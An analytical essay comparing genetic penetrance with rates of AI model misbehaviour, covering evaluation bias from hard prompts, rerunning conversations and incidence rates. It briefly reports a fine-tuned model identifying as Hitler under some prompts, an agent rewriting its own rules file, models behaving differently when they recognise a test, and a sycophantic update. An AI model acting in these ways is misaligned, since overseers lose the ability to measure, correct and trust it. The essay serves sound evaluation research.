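Penetrance can stay low even when the data improve. In *Reduced Penetrance is Common Among Predicted Loss-of-Function Variants*, Blair and Risch studied about 24,000 people with variants that software predicted would disable a gene. They removed doubtful variants, used symptoms to find missed diagnoses and excluded people with patchy records. For 25 diseases with enough data, median penetrance in UK Biobank rose from 1.7 to 18.5 per cent, and no disease in the study exceeded 80 per cent. Blair and Risch suspect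 that many of these variants leave the gene partly working.

Sharp, Colclough and colleagues (2025), in *Population Prevalence, Penetrance, and Mortality for Genetically Confirmed MODY*, checked variants carefully in 454,275 UK Biobank participants and still found that penetrance varied widely between genes:

| Gene | Diabetes by age 40 | Diabetes by age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| HNF1A | 42% | 60.6% |
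| NEUROD1 | 3.8% | 21.4% |
| PDX1 | 0% | 43.8% |
| RFX6 | 0% | 12% |

So the 6.9 per cent average is probably too low for variants that really cause disease, but the broader finding that family-based estimates are often too high for the general population holds up well.

### Machine-learning penetrance scores

A diagnosis is a yes-or-no label, which can hide early or mild disease. In *Science* in 2025, Forrest and colleagues tried to measure penetrance on a continuous scale instead. Halbritter and Olinger (2026), in *Phenotype first*, describe the method:

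1. The researchers trained a model for each of ten diseases on the health records of about 1.3 million Mount Sinai patients. From routine blood tests, measurements such as blood pressure, and details such as age, each model produces a disease score between 0 and 1.
2. They tested the models on a separate group of about 22,000 patients.
3. They applied the models to about 29,000 people with DNA data and combined the scores of each variant's carriers, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and ancestry. This gave penetrance scores for 1,648 rare variants in 31 genes.

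The scores were highest for variants that experts consider disease-causing, lowest for harmless ones and in between for uncertain ones. They also agreed with laboratory experiments on three of the genes. Carriers of variants with higher scores had related illnesses more often, but the link was modest. For polycystic kidney disease, each 0.1 increase in the score raised the odds of chronic kidney disease by 11 per cent, so carriers of a variant scoring 0.9 would have about 2.3 times the odds of carriers of one scoring 0.1.

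Some of the evidence is weak or partly circular. Halbritter and Olinger describe two uncertain kidney variants, each with only two carriers. The carriers of the variant that scored 0.89 had kidney disease, and the carriers of the one that scored 0.17 did not. The kidney model also relied mainly on blood tests of kidney function, so poor kidney function in carriers of high-scoring variants isn't surprising.

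Halbritter and Olinger mainly criticise the kidney model for using no scans or family history, which are central to diagnosing the disease. They also note that, for variants found in both BioMe and UK Biobank, scores from the two were only weakly correlated. They attribute this to differences between populations, though small numbers of carriers could also explain it. Either way, a score from one hospital system may be unreliable elsewhere.

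A continuous score can also make penetrance hard to distinguish from expressivity. If five of ten carriers score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.5, as it would be if all ten scored 0.5. In the first case half the carriers are clearly ill, while in the second all ten may have mild or uncertain signs of disease. The researchers also have not shown that the scores predict future illness. According to Mount Sinai (2025), they plan to track whether people with high-risk variants develop disease.

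### From an estimate to advice for one carrier

Even a perfect estimate of penetrance is an average over a group, and it may not be obvious which group a patient belongs to (the reference class problem). A doctor can start with why the patient was tested. A familial estimate is more suitable if the patient's relatives are ill, and a population estimate if the variant was found by chance.

The doctor should also take into account the years a patient has already stayed healthy. If F(a) is the penetrance at age a, the risk of falling ill between ages a and b for a carrier who is still healthy at a is:

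(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

For HNF1A, the figures from Sharp and colleagues give (0.606 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 32 per cent. A healthy 40-year-old carrier's risk of developing diabetes by 60 is therefore roughly half the penetrance of 60.6 per cent.

Family history can change the figure further. *The BOADICEA model of genetic susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer* gives these estimates for a healthy 40-year-old woman with a BRCA2 variant:

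| What the doctor knows about her family | Her risk of breast cancer by age 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Mother and two sisters had no breast cancer | 27% |
| Mother had it at 40 | 38% |
| Mother and one sister had it | 48% |
| Mother and both sisters had it | 55% |

These figures come from an early version of the model, and each is still an average for women with a similar family history. *Hereditary Breast Cancer* lists other factors a doctor can consider, including polygenic scores, breast density, alcohol, exercise and hormone treatment.

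A lower estimate doesn't necessarily change the advice. *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* reports that in UK Biobank, 33.9 per cent of BRCA1 carriers and 24.4 per cent of BRCA2 carriers had developed cancer by age 60. It defends these figures as more suitable for the general population than estimates from cancer clinics. Manchanda, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*, argue that the average carrier's risk is high enough to justify preventive treatment even without a family history. Both claims can be true, because a lower risk can still be above the treatment threshold.

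The doctor also has to consider how serious the disease would be and what can be done about it. Men with two copies of the haemochromatosis variant can have their iron levels checked and, if necessary, have blood removed to lower them. Almost everyone with a harmful GCK variant has raised blood sugar, but Wright and colleagues note that these carriers don't get the usual complications of diabetes. So although the GCK variant is highly penetrant, people with it may need less treatment than people with a BRCA2 variant that causes cancer in a minority of carriers by age 60.

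## Where the comparison between penetrance and AI evaluation holds and where it fails

A developer who has a model's weights still needs to know how people will use the model to estimate how often it will misbehave, much as a doctor needs to know more about a patient than which variant she carries. Penetrance is a useful comparison because geneticists have long experience with rates that vary between groups. But models differ from patients in ways that make some predictions much easier than in medicine and others harder.

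### Model Medicine and the Four Shell Model

The most detailed comparison between AI models and patients comes from Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*. Jeong, who has a medical degree, treats a model's weights as its genotype and its observable behaviour as its phenotype, with the operating environment in between. Jeong's Four Shell Model describes this environment as layers around a "Core" of weights. Despite the name, it has three main layers:

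- The Hardware Shell is the chips and software that run the model, including any rounding of the weights to save memory.
- The Hard Shell is the explicit instructions. Some apply to every agent in a system, and others give one agent a persona.
- The Soft Shell is the model's surroundings, such as its tools, its starting position and the conversation so far.

Jeong developed the idea with Agora-12, a simulated economy in which AI agents trade, negotiate and form alliances to survive. In 60 experiments, 720 agents made 24,923 decisions. The agents ran on four models: EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.

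Mistral agents survived 95 per cent of the time with a "Citizen" persona and 15 per cent with a "Merchant" one, while Haiku agents did about equally well with any persona. The language of the simulation had no clear effect on survival overall (p = 0.235), but its effect differed between models (p = 0.039). In genetics, when the effect of an environment depends on the genotype, this is called a gene-environment interaction. It corresponds to γ in the formula that splits a misbehaviour rate into parts due to the model, the setting and the combination of the two.

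The experiments are weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of agents, because they cover only four models and agents in the same simulation affect one another. Jeong's "persona sensitivity" measure is also hard to interpret. Jeong defines it as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates, which can't exceed 100 percentage points, but reports a value of 950 for Mistral.

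Jeong also acknowledges that survival is a crude measure of behaviour, that the experiments never established what is normal for a model, and that results from a simulation may not carry over to real use. Jeong initially diagnosed Mistral's extreme swings as a disorder, but now considers that a mistake and treats them as a trait. A cardiologist wouldn't diagnose heart disease just because a patient's heartbeat became irregular during hard exercise on a treadmill, and Agora-12 was likewise a stress test. Jeong ranks the Agora-12 data with medical case reports, which can suggest hypotheses but can't validate a diagnostic test.

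Jeong claims that medicine and the study of AI models share a "structural isomorphism", which is meant to be stronger than an analogy. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one match that preserves all the relevant relations, so a result about one side also holds for the other. Jeong's argument shows only that doctors and engineers both have to infer what is happening inside a complex system from indirect signs. That is a good reason to borrow medicine's methods, but it doesn't show that findings about genes will hold for model weights. Jeong lists the limits of the biological analogy as an open question.

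Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, applies one such method by writing up 20 cases of unusual model behaviour in the format of medical case reports. Only one case meets the paper's standard for a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. In the controlled case, instructions overrode a model's usual cooperative behaviour, but the effect varied by game. On Jeong's index of influence, it was 0.75 in a game about trust and 0.10 in chess.

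No published work appears to apply penetrance to AI models. Research combining the two subjects tends to use AI to estimate penetrance in patients, as Mount Sinai did. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses the language of inheritance to trace which models descend from which, but its "DNA" is a summary of how a model responds, which is closer to a phenotype in Jeong's scheme. The comparison with penetrance is therefore not an established position, and each point of it has to be judged separately.

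### Why a rate needs a stated population

The comparison holds best on its central point, that neither a gene variant nor a set of weights determines the outcome on its own. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which models sometimes identified as Hitler after extra training. They did so in 31 per cent of cases without a system prompt, 69 per cent when the system prompt told them to be funny when role-playing, and zero per cent when it told them to adopt an unexpected character. The weights were the same each time, so no single figure can describe how often the models identify as Hitler.

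Geneticists state penetrance for a particular age and should also say whom they studied. A developer who publishes a misbehaviour rate should likewise state the instructions, tools, users and dates it covers. This applies even to tests run with default settings, because a default is still a setting. *MTI* (2026) profiles the temperaments of ten models with their default system prompts and no custom instructions, to isolate tendencies that come from the weights. It leaves the effects of other system prompts to later work.

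Expressivity also has a counterpart in AI evaluation, which is the severity of a failure. If two models falsely claim equally often to have finished a task, but one does so when formatting a document and the other when checking the dose of a drug, the second is far more dangerous.

### Hard prompts as a clinic sample

A clinic that estimates penetrance from its own patients will overestimate it, because carriers who fall ill are more likely to visit the clinic. A safety evaluation has a similar bias if its prompts come from conversations in which earlier models failed.

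In a hypothetical example, a model handles ten million conversations. Hard prompts make up 0.1 per cent of them, and the model fails on 5 per cent of the hard prompts.

| Conversations | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| All others | 9,990,000 | 0.001% | About 100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 0.006% | About 600 |

If w is the share of hard prompts, h the failure rate on them and e the failure rate on everything else, the overall rate is:

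r = wh + (1 − w)e = 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 6 per 100,000

The test's failure rate of 5 per cent is 5,000 per 100,000, more than 800 times the overall rate. The formula for clinic samples explains the gap. A test made up of all the hard prompts would include 500 of the 600 failures, or 83 per cent, but only 0.095 per cent of the conversations that went well. A failure is therefore about 880 times as likely as a success to be in the test. Multiplying the true odds of failure, about 1 to 16,700, by 880 gives odds of about 1 to 19, which is the test's failure rate of 5 per cent.

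A developer who knew w and e could correct the score. In practice, hard prompts are a selection of difficult cases, and nobody knows what share of ordinary traffic they represent. The figures that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 show how much the correction would have to vary:

| Behaviour | Failures on hard prompts | Cases per 100,000 in use | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
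| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | About 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratio also changes from one release to the next. For harassment, it was about 750 for GPT-5 and 420 for GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had corrected GPT-5.1's test score using GPT-5's ratio, it would have predicted 39 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 70.4.

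OpenAI uses a fixed correction for one test in its GPT-5.4 system card. The test looks for harmful stereotypes in responses to users with typically male or female names, using prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI says it chose these prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. This is better than reporting the raw score as if it described ordinary use. But if the ratio between the test rate and the rate in ordinary use varies as much as it does for harassment, the corrected figure could be off by a factor of about two.

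The comparison with a clinic fails in one respect: patients are there because of their own illness, whereas hard prompts come from the failures of older models, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose that an old and a new model each always fail on 10 per cent of prompts, and that the two models fail independently. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model will fail every prompt and the new one only 10 per cent. The new model will look ten times as safe, although the two are equally safe in use. Developers can avoid this by selecting prompts with a third model that isn't being compared.

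### Copies share all their weights

Carriers of the same BRCA2 variant differ in the rest of their genomes, which can greatly change their risk of cancer. Copies of a model share all their weights, so they are more like identical twins. This makes prediction easier than in medicine, because a developer can test one copy and learn how likely every other copy is to fail on the same input. But a flaw affects every copy at once, which makes the total number of failures harder to predict.

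A closer match to a gene variant would be a training method that developers apply to several different models. In a small experiment, Jeong disrupted parts of three models while they answered a factual question, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The tuning made Gemma more fragile and Llama more robust, and left Qwen's failure count unchanged at 3 in 24 disruptions. Early geneticists similarly found that a fruit-fly variant's effects differed between the strains they bred it into.

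If a training method caused a fault in some models and not in others, the share of affected models would be a penetrance in nearly the medical sense. Three models and one question are far too few to estimate that share. Estimating it would be harder than in medicine because it would require many unrelated models, and large ones are extremely expensive to train.

### Illness once, misbehaviour many times

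Doctors usually count a disease once per person, so penetrance can only rise with age, whereas a model can misbehave in any number of conversations. This makes rates of misbehaviour easier to measure than rates of disease, because a popular chatbot has millions of chances to fail every day. Lian and colleagues had only 18 deaths from which to estimate the penetrance of a prion variant in the healthy carriers they followed.

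The result is harder to turn into one person's risk. If the risk were the same in every conversation, at 6 failures per 100,000, someone would have a 5.8 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 conversations and a 45 per cent chance in 10,000. The number of conversations has the same role here as age does in penetrance, except that everyone ages at the same speed, while some people use a chatbot hundreds of times as much as others.

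### Running the same situation again

Prediction is much easier for AI models than in medicine, where a doctor can't rerun a patient's life. A developer can give a model the same conversation a thousand times. Jeong points out that researchers can also copy the model, treat one copy and leave the other alone, so the treatment is the only difference between them.

*Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map* (2026), a theoretical study of evolution, defines penetrance as the probability that one genotype produces a given phenotype in the presence of random noise. This definition fits these reruns closely. For a language model, the noise is the random draw among the options that the weights and the context leave open, a description taken from *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026).

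Developers can rerun failures to find out whether they come from a few bad situations or from bad luck spread over many. In the invented case with hard prompts, the model might have a 5 per cent chance of failing on each hard prompt, or it might always fail on 5 per cent of them and never on the rest. The overall rate is 6 per 100,000 either way. The chance that a randomly chosen failure happens again when rerun is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is the failure probability of each conversation. This is about 4 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second. Fixing a handful of situations would therefore help a lot in the second case but very little in the first.

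Unlike a doctor, who can't separate a patient from their past in this way, a developer can also test whether a behaviour comes from the model's weights or from the context by starting a new conversation, which removes the old context and leaves the weights unchanged.

The advantage is smaller for long tasks, because a developer can rerun a model but not the user or the outside world. Williams and colleagues found that even in ordinary chat, rerunning a prompt in slightly different software may not reproduce the situation.

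### Users and agents can change the setting

Some people look for prompts that make a model fail, and share the ones that work. Carriers of a gene variant have no similar reason to seek out what would make them ill, and those who know their risk often try to reduce it. In the invented case, if publicity about a jailbreak raised the share of hard prompts from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the overall failure rate would rise from 6 to about 51 per 100,000, even though the model was no more likely to fail on any given prompt. Prediction is therefore harder than in medicine, because the share of risky situations can depend on what people learn about the model after its release.

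An agent may also change its own setting. Jeong describes one that had permission to edit the file defining its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes, such as removing the phrase "eager to please". Jeong notes that living things also alter their environments, but more slowly and less directly. One agent can't show how common such changes are, but a test using the original file might be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour a month later.

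### A model may recognise the test

A gene variant has the same effect whether or not anyone is testing for it, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This makes its behaviour after deployment harder to predict, and an evaluation can either overestimate or underestimate how often the model will behave unsafely.

Blood pressure is a better medical parallel here than penetrance. Some people's readings are higher in a clinic than at home, and doctors can check for this by giving them a monitor to wear during the day. Deployment simulation is a partial equivalent of the monitor, because its prompts come from ordinary use.

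### Every release is a new case

A BRCA2 variant stays the same as it passes from parent to child, so doctors can combine data on its carriers over decades, but developers replace their models within months. The study by Williams and colleagues had only three earlier models to use in predicting GPT-5.4's behaviour. With so little history, predicting a model's behaviour is harder than predicting the effects of a well-studied variant, and more like advising the first family known to carry a new one.

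Earlier releases still help with prediction, because a new model often resembles the last one. For nine of the 20 behaviours in that study, GPT-5.4's rate was within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's. *LLM DNA* similarly claims that fine-tuned models inherit DNA close to their parent models'. But it defines descent as a limited change in how a model responds, so some similarity is built into the definition. A change that is small on average could also be large in rare settings, where severe harm may occur.

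*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation, from evolutionary genetics, to estimate how a model's traits change during training. In its usual form, the equation is:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in that trait. The covariance measures selection, which raises the trait's average if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term measures changes between parent and offspring. For a language model, the population is its possible responses, and a response "reproduces" when training makes it more likely.

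The researchers check these estimates against trait levels they measure directly in fresh responses. The method could help a developer see a trait growing before release, an advantage doctors don't have with a newly discovered variant. However, the estimates apply to a chosen set of evaluation prompts, so the developer still has to predict what users will ask.

### Incidence rates and drug trials

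Another medical measure that might suit AI models is the incidence rate, which divides the number of new cases by the time people spent at risk. Hospitals, for example, can measure falls per 1,000 patient-days. An incidence rate can count several falls by one patient, so it suits repeated misbehaviour better than penetrance does. A rate per 100,000 conversations is already a kind of incidence rate, with conversations in place of time. For agents, dividing by hours of work or number of actions might be better than dividing by number of tasks, because one task may take a minute and another ten hours.

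Epidemiologists can also adjust an incidence rate for a different population. They measure the rate rᵢ in each subgroup, then weight it by that subgroup's share wᵢ of the new population:

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Suppose a company builds a product on the model in the invented case, and 2 per cent of the product's conversations contain hard prompts. The product's expected rate is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 101 per 100,000, compared with 6 for the developer's own users. This calculation assumes that only the mix of conversations differs. It would be wrong if the company's instructions also changed how the model responds to a given prompt, as instructions did in the Hitler example.

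Incidence is the better measure for reporting what a model did after release, but it doesn't explain why a test predicted that behaviour poorly. The gap between a drug's efficacy (its benefit in clinical trials) and its effectiveness (its benefit in ordinary care) is a closer parallel. The two can differ because trials often exclude people with other illnesses and make sure participants take their pills.

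*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) gives similar reasons for the gap between tests and use in medical AI. The real environment differs from the controlled one, people use the tool in unexpected ways, and benchmarks measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. In one example, a benchmark assumed that users would describe everything relevant in one clear prompt and follow the model's advice perfectly. Real patients may leave out a symptom or misunderstand the answer. The paper argues that developers should state such assumptions, and that benchmark data alone can't confirm some of them.

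Drug trials are a better comparison than penetrance or incidence for judging how well a test predicts behaviour after release, because the same drug is observed both in trials and in ordinary use. Like AI evaluations, drug trials can also miss rare harms. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

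Drug trials are also an imperfect comparison. Drugs tend to work less well in practice than in trials, so doctors have some idea which way to adjust. Safety evaluations can overstate or understate the rate of failure, because hard prompts exaggerate it and a model that recognises a test may behave more safely than it would in use. A drug also stays chemically the same after approval, while a developer may change a model's instructions and safeguards every few weeks.

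Medical researchers can measure effectiveness with a pragmatic trial, which randomly assigns treatments to ordinary patients in ordinary care. Developers can do the equivalent more cheaply by giving a new model to a random sample of users and comparing its misbehaviour rate with the old model's over the same weeks. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have served this purpose if the company had tracked sycophancy.
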